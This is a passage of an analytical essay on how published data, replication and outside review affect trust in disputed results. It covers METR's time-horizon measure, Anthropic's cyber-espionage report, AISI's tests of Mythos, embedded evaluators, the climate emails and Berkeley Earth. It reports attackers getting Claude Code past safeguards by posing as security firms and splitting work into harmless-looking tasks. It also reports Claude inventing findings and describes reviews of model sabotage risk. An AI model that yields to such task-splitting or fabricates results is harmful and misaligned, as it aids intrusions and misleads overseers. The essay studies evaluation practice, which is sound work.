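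*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how the time horizons depend on the times people took to complete the tasks. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the models' confidence intervals by only 14 percent, but a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which suggests that METR's decision to ignore failures made the models look weaker. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of hourly pay, because that would require timing new people.

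In January METR (2026) also released a new version of its measure, with 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. The new version made progress look faster, with horizons since 2023 doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR published both sets of data and explained which models' horizons had changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, while one GPT-4 version's fell by 57 percent. A reader who suspects that the change suits an organization worried about rapid progress can therefore compare the two versions.

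In March METR disclosed a mistake in its own analysis that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. When it reran its calculations, it found that many other reasonable choices would also lower those horizons, though usually to values within the published ranges. Those ranges had become very wide because the best models could by then do nearly all the tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

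*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), by statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, is the most thorough outside check. It reproduced the chart from METR's public data and then built new statistical models. It found that tasks taking a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Its estimates predicted AI models' success on unseen tasks better than METR's did, and the paper did not challenge the exponential trend.

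METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Sayash Kapoor, who holds the "normal technology" view, welcomed the change. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that time horizons were now doubling every 3.6 months.

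The day after the update, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam questions how much we can learn about messy real work from a benchmark, and METR's own staff have made milder versions of this criticism.

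Openness has not ended the dispute over METR's time horizon, but most of the dispute is now about task selection, human completion times and extrapolation, which people can investigate. Even Witkin's accusation that METR relied on its "peers" was about a step in the method. We can't be sure that openness caused this focus on method, because people who download a data file probably cared about method already. Openness has more clearly helped METR's accuracy, since outsiders have produced better estimates and found where the chart misleads.

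### Anthropic's espionage report

Anthropic released much less in November 2025, when it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations and broken into a handful of them. The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

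Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence. He told Senator Chris Murphy, who had reacted with alarm, that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. The Stack reported his comments along with many complaints from security researchers. LeCun had a stake too, because Meta gave away many of its models.

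Anthropic's text gives his charge only weak support. It recommends sharing information about threats, better detection and stronger safeguards, but does not call for legislation. It also discloses that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A company trying only to frighten people would probably have left that out. But Anthropic sells AI and advises security teams to try using it for defense, so it is easier to argue that the company has a conflict of interest than that it plans to outlaw competitors.

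The complaint about missing evidence was much stronger. A threat report normally includes indicators of compromise, such as the web domains the attackers used and digital fingerprints of their files, so that other organizations can search their own networks for them. Anthropic published none. A security specialist who goes by djnn added that it did not identify the attackers' tools either, and concluded that hardly any of the information was verifiable. The Stack contrasted this with an October report by the security firm Volexity, which published indicators for another group that it believed used AI. Volexity explained that it had inferred this from signs such as nonsensical decisions and the pace of the attacks, and admitted that no single sign was conclusive.

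Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, responded in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. Private sharing is a reasonable way to help defenders without alerting the attackers, but it did not help skeptics who had not received the indicators. Anthropic could have asked one or two recipients to confirm publicly that the indicators were real.

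Anthropic also did not say exactly what the headline figure of 80 to 90 percent measured. It cited the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. A share of commands would mean little, since any automated scanner sends far more commands than the person who starts it. Working time is a more meaningful measure, and two examples in the report allow a rough calculation. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human for 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of the time is about 1 to 14 percent, which roughly fits Anthropic's estimate.

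But neither example includes the time it took to build the system that ran Claude. Klein told CyberScoop that people built it and that this was the hardest part of the operation. He also said people reviewed Claude's results before it moved to the next step, and that the whole campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten. "One operator did the work of ten after a lot of preparation" would have been less dramatic than "80 to 90 percent" and easier to defend.

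Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticized the MIT ransomware paper, objected that the attackers used only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but listed what outsiders still didn't know, including how often people had to step in, where Claude had made things up, and which tasks ordinary software could have done as quickly. Publishing most of that information would not identify a victim or help an attacker much. Unlike the MIT researchers, Anthropic had the logs and could have counted the interventions and fabrications.

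Publishing the numbers in a clear table would also have limited the exaggeration. CyberScoop reported that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organizations, but Anthropic had said the group targeted roughly 30 and succeeded with a handful.

CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. The agency said these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This supports both Anthropic's warning that AI would make attacks easier to carry out and Beaumont's point that the techniques were familiar. It doesn't show whether the 80 to 90 percent figure was accurate for the 2025 campaign.

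### The climate emails

Climate scientists saw what can happen when researchers withhold data from people they distrust. In November 2009, shortly before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone hacked a server at the University of East Anglia and published more than a thousand emails from its Climatic Research Unit, which helped maintain one of the main records of global temperature. In a 1999 email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". He meant a decline in temperatures estimated from certain tree rings, which had stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960, but many people thought he meant that the planet was cooling.

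Critics had been asking the unit for its weather station data for years. In 2005 Jones refused one of them because "your aim is to try and find something wrong with it". The unit also had a better reason, since some national weather services had supplied their records on condition that the unit not share them. Over a few days in July 2009, the unit received about 60 requests under Britain's freedom of information law. Many came from readers of a skeptical blog, and scientists saw them as harassment. The emails also showed Jones asking a colleague to delete correspondence about a UN climate report.

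Several inquiries followed in Britain and the United States, and none found that the scientists had fabricated data. The fullest British review, led by Muir Russell, concluded in July 2010 that their honesty was not in doubt but that they had consistently failed to be open enough. It also said the 1999 graph that Jones had been discussing was misleading, because it did not explain how he had joined the two kinds of data. To test the accusation that the unit had manipulated the station data, Russell's team downloaded public records, wrote its own code and got similar results. It estimated that a competent researcher could write the code in less than two days.

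The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, had released data from more than 1,500 stations in December 2009, and later the code that combined them. The university released nearly all the rest in July 2011, after a ruling by the information regulator. It left out only 19 stations in Poland, which had refused permission. The temperature record held up after the release, so the secrecy that the unit had defended for years had protected very little.

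Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale University and his colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the leak. Between late 2008 and January 2010, the share who trusted scientists for information on global warming fell from 83 to 74 percent, and the share who believed warming was happening fell from 71 to 57 percent. A recession and a cold winter may also have contributed, and only 29 percent had heard about the emails. About half of those, or roughly 15 percent of the public, said the story had reduced their trust in climate scientists. The loss of trust was concentrated among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values.

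By June 2010 the share of people who believed warming was happening had recovered slightly, to 61 percent. This was before the last inquiries reported and the full data became public, so neither can explain the change. Nobody seems to have measured whether releasing the station data persuaded anyone. The release answered the charge that the unit was hiding a flaw in the record, but most of the people who had lost trust probably would never have looked at the data.

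### Experiments on openness and trust

The evidence that openness makes ordinary readers more trusting is modest. In *Open science and public trust in science*, Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues used a survey of 504 Germans and an experiment with another 588 to test whether people trust research more when scientists make their materials, data and code available. Both studies found some evidence that they do, but the experiment's results were less consistent. Neither study found that openness makes up for distrust of private funding, so an AI company should not expect publishing its code to remove doubts about an evaluation it paid for.

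Some journals put badges on papers whose authors have shared their data or preregistered their plans. *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* (2022) reports experiments with 270 student teachers, 250 social scientists and 257 members of the public. Participants saw studies with badges, studies marked as lacking them, or studies that didn't mention badges. Among students and scientists, badges affected trust as the researchers expected. Among the public, the data did not support the idea that studies with badges earn more trust than studies that don't mention them. The public's trust differed only between studies with badges and studies marked as lacking them, so badges may mostly harm researchers who fail to earn them.

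Explaining why openness matters can help a little. Methner, Dahme and Menzel (2023), in *The "Replication Crisis" and Trust in Psychological Science*, showed 390 people in Germany one of two videos about the many published psychology findings that don't hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. One video covered the problem and its causes, and the other added three and a half minutes about reforms such as preregistration and open data. Most participants had never heard of the problem.

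| Trust, from 1 to 7 | Problem only | Problem and reforms |
|---|---|---|
| In researchers | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| In current findings | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| In findings from before the crisis | 4.4 | 3.7 |

Hearing about the reforms raised trust in researchers by about a quarter of a standard deviation and lowered trust in older findings by much more. That is sensible, since people who learn what good practice looks like will notice its absence in older work. But every participant heard about the problem, so the experiment can't show whether researchers would have kept more trust by saying nothing. Earlier experiments with short written explanations found no gain from mentioning reforms.

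Two talks at 2025 meetings of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS) were less encouraging. *The influence of communication about the replication crisis on public trust* (2025) reported that telling people about the replication crisis, questionable research practices and open science reduced their trust in science. The published summary gives no figures and does not separate the three topics, so the drop may have come entirely from hearing about the crisis and questionable practices. *Trust in (open) science* (2025) described a survey of 276 Austrians in which a short introduction to open science did not increase trust in studies that followed open science practices.

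Like the preregistration experiment about caffeine, these studies provide little evidence about readers with a political reason to reject a result. They also measured reactions to a label or a description, whereas METR's critics reacted to the actual files, and some changed their minds about particular points after analyzing them.

A public report on an AI evaluation can link to the data and briefly say what the authors withheld and why. It probably doesn't need to discuss past failures in science. The Austrian researchers also worried that people could use signs of openness to make misinformation look trustworthy. For example, a company could post a folder of files that omits the scores needed to check its claim. Signs of openness are harder to fake if authors publish a script that calculates the headline number from the released data, and ask a critic to run it before publication.

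## Having outsiders repeat the work

Publishing the files behind a result helps only if outsiders use them. In a third-party replication, the work is repeated by people who neither produced the original result nor answer to those who did. People use the term for three different tasks. The table applies each one to the invented office benchmark, on which the institute reported a 12-point lead for an AI model.

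| Job | What an outsider would do | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | Run the institute's code on its data | Whether the 12 points follow from the files | Whether the institute picked tasks that models do well |
| Repeating | Write new office tasks and test the model and new workers on them | Whether the lead survives a change of tasks and people | Why the two results differ, if they do |
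| Reviewing | Read the institute's notes, logs and unpublished results | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Anything the institute kept back |

Rerunning an analysis on the same data takes little work but proves the least. Auspurg and Brüderl got the same numbers as Borjas and Breznau from the immigration data and still rejected their conclusion. Repeating a test proves more when the results match, but a mismatch is hard to interpret, since either test could contain a mistake or the two could have measured different things. A reviewer has to trust the owner to be honest about what evidence exists, but when a company can't publish its evidence, a review may be the only outside check.

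### A skeptic rebuilds the temperature record

After the climate emails leaked in 2009, Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had criticized climate research, set out to rebuild the land temperature record while taking skeptics' complaints into account. People on the mainstream side were the first to distrust his Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature project. Carbon Brief's *Sceptics make BEST U-turn as study indicates warming* (2011) reports that people criticized it for accepting $150,000 from the Charles G. Koch Foundation and for including only one climate scientist, Judith Curry, whom skeptics admired for attacking the scientific consensus. Ken Caldeira, a climate scientist who accepted the existing temperature records, also helped fund it.

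Mosher and Hausfather, who both worked on Berkeley Earth, report in *A new release from Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature* that NASA's record used about 7,000 weather stations and the Climatic Research Unit's used 4,228, because their methods needed stations whose records overlapped for long periods. Skeptics suspected that this selection exaggerated the warming. Berkeley Earth addressed that complaint by using 36,866 stations, including ones with short records.

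Skeptics also distrusted the adjustments made to temperature records. When a station moves uphill or gets a new thermometer, its readings jump for reasons that have nothing to do with the climate. Other groups estimated the size of the jump and corrected for it. Berkeley Earth's software cut the record at the jump and treated the two pieces as separate stations, so nobody had to decide how much to add or subtract. It did this automatically, to keep human bias out, and produced 179,928 fragments. The project then estimated temperatures between stations with kriging, a statistical method that gives more weight to the nearby stations whose readings are most informative about a place.

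The new record agreed well with the older ones from about 1875 and extended back to 1753. Muller told a committee of the House of Representatives in March 2011 that stations rated poor and stations rated good showed very similar warming.

Roger Pielke Sr., a climate scientist who had long disputed the accuracy of the surface record, objected that matching trends were no surprise if Muller had used much the same raw data. That objection applies to many replications. Berkeley Earth could answer it well because it had also run the analysis using only the stations that NASA and the Climatic Research Unit left out, and got the same result. All the data and code were free to download.

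### What Watts had promised

Anthony Watts, who ran the popular skeptical blog Watts Up With That, had argued for years that badly placed thermometers inflated the warming trend. He visited Muller's team and helped it choose stations. In March 2011 he wrote that he was "prepared to accept whatever result they produce", even one that proved him wrong. That October, he called the team's paper on station quality "fatally flawed" and said it should not be considered for publication until the team had reworked it. *The BEST Kind of Skepticism*, a post on Skeptical Science, a site that rebuts climate skeptics, sets the two statements side by side.

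Watts complained that the team had publicized its papers before peer review, which has no bearing on whether they were right. He also objected that the team had compared good and bad stations from 1950 to 2010, although he thought his volunteers' ratings of the stations were reliable only for the last 30 years. The second objection is sensible in principle, though Skeptical Science dismisses it. A station rated poor today may have been a good one in 1955, and mixing the two would blur any difference between the groups. Repeating the comparison over 30 years would address this, and Watts had already coauthored a paper that did so. Muller's team wrote that none of its own conclusions disagreed with that paper.

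Watts had promised to accept a result without saying which years, stations or draft would count, so he was free to object to any of them later. In an adversarial collaboration, he would have had to settle those points before he saw the answer. When a critic says "I'll believe it if you run it properly", evaluators should ask what "properly" means and publish the answer before running the test.

Curry's objections were narrower. In October 2011 she supported making the draft papers public and thought the new data set deserved a press release, but said that Muller was overselling the results and that two of the papers, including the one on station quality, were not ready. Her criticism grew sharper in July 2012, when the project announced that greenhouse gases were the best explanation for the warming. The project had fitted the temperature record to a combination of volcanic sulfate and the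 logarithm of carbon dioxide levels, an analysis Curry called "way over simplistic". Her objection was reasonable, because a close fit can't rule out some other cause that rose over the same period. In the same comment she called the temperature record itself the best land data set available.

### Whom Berkeley Earth persuaded

Nobody seems to have surveyed skeptics before and after the project, so the evidence comes from individual reactions. The project persuaded Muller, who announced in the New York Times that he now believed humans were causing global warming. Curry accepted the data but not the explanation, and Watts accepted neither.

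Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist on the mainstream side, was critical of the project. In *Let the games begin!* (2012), he wrote that Muller had discovered nothing new, and that the other side had simply decided Muller had never been a true skeptic. He expected almost nothing to have changed two weeks later. But he called the project's code and database, mostly the work of Robert Rohde, a useful advance. The two scientists disagreed about nearly everything else in the affair, so their agreement on the data is probably the project's clearest success.

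One reason it had no wider effect is that few people's views depended on the question it answered. Curry pointed out that most people's skepticism had little to do with details of the land temperature record and was mainly about how much of the warming humans had caused. The temperature record was not a crux, in the sense used by the forecasting project on AI catastrophe. In the comments on Curry's blog, one reader counted the papers as a victory for skeptics, because nobody had denied that the world had warmed. Another replied that plenty of people had, and that the new papers had not changed his mind.

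The same could easily happen in AI. If critics doubt a forecast of catastrophe because they think nobody can predict such things, even a flawless replication of the survey behind it will not change their minds.

### Checking the claims about Mythos

When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Only Anthropic and its chosen partners could use the model, so most skeptics had to base their arguments on the announcement. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* collects those arguments. Anthropic had made a similar claim about its previous model, Opus 4.6, which it credited with finding more than 500 vulnerabilities. On one well-known cybersecurity benchmark, Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6 percent and Mythos 83.1, which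 Newport considered steady progress. Researchers had also shown that small, cheap models could find some of the same flaws. Newport concluded that people should discount almost everything AI companies claim until someone has verified it independently.

The skeptics' replication needed checking too. A reader of Newport's blog pointed out that AISLE, the security company behind the small-model tests, had given the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint about what to look for. AISLE says this in its report and describes the results as an upper limit on what these models would achieve alone. Mythos, by contrast, had searched whole programs. The reader added that the head of Hugging Face, whom Newport cited as a separate confirmation, was only repeating AISLE's finding, so Newport had counted one experiment twice. The rise from 66.6 to 83.1 percent on the benchmark means that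 the model failed about half as often, which is a bigger change than a 16-point rise may seem.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, ran the first detailed test by an official body. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* used tasks AISI had been developing since 2023 and did not try to repeat Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities. Some were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert level, which no model could complete before April 2025.

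AISI had also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

AISI limited its conclusions because Mythos started with access to the network, faced no defenders, and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended systems by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment. AISI noted that this failure is little evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers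 before reaching that equipment.

### What three successes in ten can support

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a wide range of true success rates. If the true rate were 6.7 percent, three or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 65 percent, three or fewer would be equally rare. The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from about 7 to 65 percent.

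The claim that Mythos "succeeds 30 percent of the time" is too strong. Narrowing the uncertainty to about 10 percentage points either side would take around 80 attempts, and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each one. Even then, the estimate would apply only to this one network. Ten attempts on each of eight networks would be much more informative about attacks in general.

For some purposes, though, the interval matters less than it seems. An attacker who can try again needs only one success.

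| True success rate | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 30% | 52% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% |
| 65% | 99% | Almost certain |

The result is strong evidence that the model can complete the attack, but it gives little evidence of how reliably it does so. The average number of steps is a better way to compare models than the count of complete successes, because it also uses information from failed attempts.

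AISI tested Mythos again the next month, with results dated May 13 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

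AISI was testing a newer version of the model, so this was not a repeat of the April test. The rise from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten is not good evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly 37 percent of the time. The newer version's completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the model had improved.

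The difference between versions also explains part of the public argument about Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) distinguishes an early internal version from the stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners on April 7. Some comparisons used the early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. People who said that Mythos was nothing special were accurately describing that version, not the one Anthropic's partners were using. Anyone who repeats an AI evaluation should state exactly which version they tested and ask the company whether it is the one people will get.

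### The half of the claim that held up

Epoch AI also separated finding a software flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic had announced the two abilities together. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Many of the older benchmarks did not show the gap between the two models because both scored close to the maximum.

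The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, just after Mythos arrived. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and extensive searching with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. The most informative case was curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose developers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

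Epoch concluded that the claims about Mythos were not just hype, although it could not confirm a large jump in finding vulnerabilities. Its review of public evidence used some scores from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reports, so it would repeat any mistakes in those reports. But Epoch rated a competitor's model well above OpenAI's, even though OpenAI is one of its clients.

It is hard to find anyone who changed their mind because of these tests. Shah reported the institute's work as a third-party assessment that balanced talk of marketing hype against talk of a major shift, and supposed the truth lay somewhere in between. That suggests the tests moved at least some news coverage away from the extremes. Their effect on committed skeptics is unknown, and by June two months of reports from companies that had used the model had also shaped the argument. A cleaner test of whether such work changes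 minds would record what named critics expect before the results come out.

### Reviewing a company's evidence

Outsiders can't repeat the work behind some claims. When Anthropic says its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, it relies partly on how its own staff use models that nobody else has. Since 2025, it has asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to review such arguments.

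METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that there was a very low but not negligible risk of two of its models acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR asked for further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR warned that its methods would not hold up against a company trying to game the review.

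A review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was much more critical. By then, Anthropic's models had done so well on most of its automated tests of autonomy that the tests could no longer show much about the limits of what the models could do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher there. Even if all 16 had said it could not, the true share of staff who thought it could might be as high as 17 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

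METR found that Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". It objected to the survey's framing and pointed out that its own research had shown that people judge this kind of thing badly. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence, but it agreed because its own tests of the model and several weeks of public use had shown no sign of such abilities.

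METR's review of Anthropic's report is a useful model for reviewing disputed results. METR judged the conclusion and the evidence separately, so neither Anthropic nor its critics could quote the review as a simple pass or fail. It also published two versions of the review, one on the report as first received and one on the changes Anthropic was expected to make, and recommended the first to readers. If METR had published only the second, readers would not have known how weak Anthropic's first draft was.

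The third case shows what an outsider can learn from private material. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. The central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public sentence was true, but "about two" would have been more informative.

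In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning, something readers of the public report could not have established.

METR's separate assessment of Anthropic, published on the same day in November, estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that one researcher had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This is some evidence against the charge that METR finds whatever results would alarm it, but the team members were recalling their expectations after they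 knew the answer. Forecasts registered in advance would be more convincing.

### Access and control over publication

The strongest objection to METR's reviews is that METR is too close to Anthropic. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has.

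An outside tester's report is weaker evidence if the tester may not be independent. In the first section's example, an honest test's report of danger raised a reader's estimate from 20 to 67 percent. Suppose the company has already reported danger, and the reader ignores that because the company would have reported danger either way. If there is an even chance that the outside tester will repeat the company's answer instead of running that test honestly, the tester's report of danger raises the estimate only from 20 to 29 percent.

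Gyges's criticism of METR is stronger on friendships and power than on money. METR refuses company funding and now also rules out donations made or directed by employees of the leading companies, which is stricter than the rule in its earlier appeal to donors. But Gyges's argument goes too far if it implies that METR's reviews are worthless, because a captured reviewer would hardly have written that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

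It is easier to check what a reviewer can see and what it can publish than whether its staff have friends at the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought evaluators inside in the fall of 2026, on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team of six from METR would get company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk assessors. Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

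OpenAI announced its version a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), who each work on an agreed subject and publish their own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the program looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

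| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | Who controls what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November | Private risk report, internal data and interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact anything not public. METR could say that it had, and whether the findings depended on it |
| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October | Internal tools, and staff whom Anthropic encourages to talk to them | Anthropic can redact only fixed categories. METR can say whether it agrees |
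| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own safety controls | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays. Apollo can explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models' behavior | OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

Under its wider right to redact, Anthropic cut most of METR's best evidence, so readers had to trust METR's conclusion. Mowshowitz regretted the redactions but thought the report was worth having despite them, and suggested that Congress should demand the full version. The narrower categories should leave more in, although a phrase like "how its models are built" could cover a lot in a report about AI research.

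Apollo Research insisted on the right to describe the conditions it works under, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" and treats as essential. A reader who learns that evaluators never saw a certain kind of data can at least avoid drawing conclusions about it. Apollo has worked jointly with OpenAI before, which probably makes its staff better at the job but gives critics the same grounds for objection that they have with METR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a job closer to an audit, in which its staff will examine how well OpenAI's existing tests capture behavior such as deception. They may well find that a test is poor, but OpenAI still chose which tests exist.

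A company's right to ask evaluators to delay publication is a serious concern because leading models last only months. A finding published after the company has replaced a model comes too late to help people decide whether to use that model. Companies and evaluators could set a maximum delay in the contract and publish that limit.

Outsiders need more than access to repeat a result. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). (Anthropic says it is in early discussions about Hugging Face becoming an evaluator.) Two teams from different organizations could analyze the same private data separately and compare what they found, which would show how much the conclusions depend on the reviewer.

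### Are government testers neutral?

A government laboratory doesn't need a company's fees, so companies can't easily buy a favorable result from it. But critics say it belongs to a state with interests of its own. AISI's tests of Mythos attracted little suspicion of this kind, perhaps because the British government had no obvious reason to make an American company's model look more or less dangerous than it was. A skeptic could still argue that a body set up to measure the dangers of AI has an interest in finding some.

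The American evaluations of DeepSeek were a harder case. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and it was comparing American products with a Chinese competitor. Lutnick's boast about the 2025 results and NIST's instruction to its partners to drop "AI fairness" gave critics further grounds for doubt. There seems to be no survey of how the public or AI researchers rate such testers, so it is unclear how common these doubts are.

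Epoch AI and CAISI both found a lag, though Epoch AI's average for downloadable models was half of CAISI's 2026 figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A reader who suspects national bias can reasonably believe that DeepSeek was behind but be unsure how far.

DeepSeek's models are free to download, so a critic of CAISI with some computing time can run the same public benchmarks on them and publish the result. AISI's critics can't do this with Mythos, which the institute tested while the model was restricted. The tester's neutrality therefore matters more for Mythos, because readers have to take the scores on trust.

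Governments could make their evaluations more credible by asking a laboratory in another country to repeat them, preferably one whose government would have preferred a different result. They could also publish the figures before any minister comments on them. Even separate evaluators may have ties to each other. METR lists AISI among its funders, so a critic could fairly treat agreement between the two as somewhat less than two independent confirmations.

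## Scoring forecasts against what happened

Forecasters can answer a charge of bias in a way other researchers can't, because the events they forecast eventually happen or don't. If their politics affected their numbers, their errors should lean toward the answer they wanted. But nobody can check this unless the forecasters worded their forecasts so that a stranger can tell whether they came true.

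### Writing a forecast that can fail

A forecast needs an event, a threshold, a deadline, a source that will settle the question and a probability. "The AI bubble will burst" names only the event. Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus, the critic of AI hype) were much more specific in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. They defined a crash using revenue that three prominent companies publish. One criterion was whether Nvidia's data center revenue would fall below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. Remmelt thought there was about a 25 percent chance of winning the bet, and Marcus thought Remmelt's chance was about 4 percent.

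Forecasting tournaments usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If something happens after you gave it a 10 percent chance, you score (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. If you gave it 60 percent, you score 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the 10 percent forecast scores 0.01 and the 60 percent forecast scores 0.36. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time.

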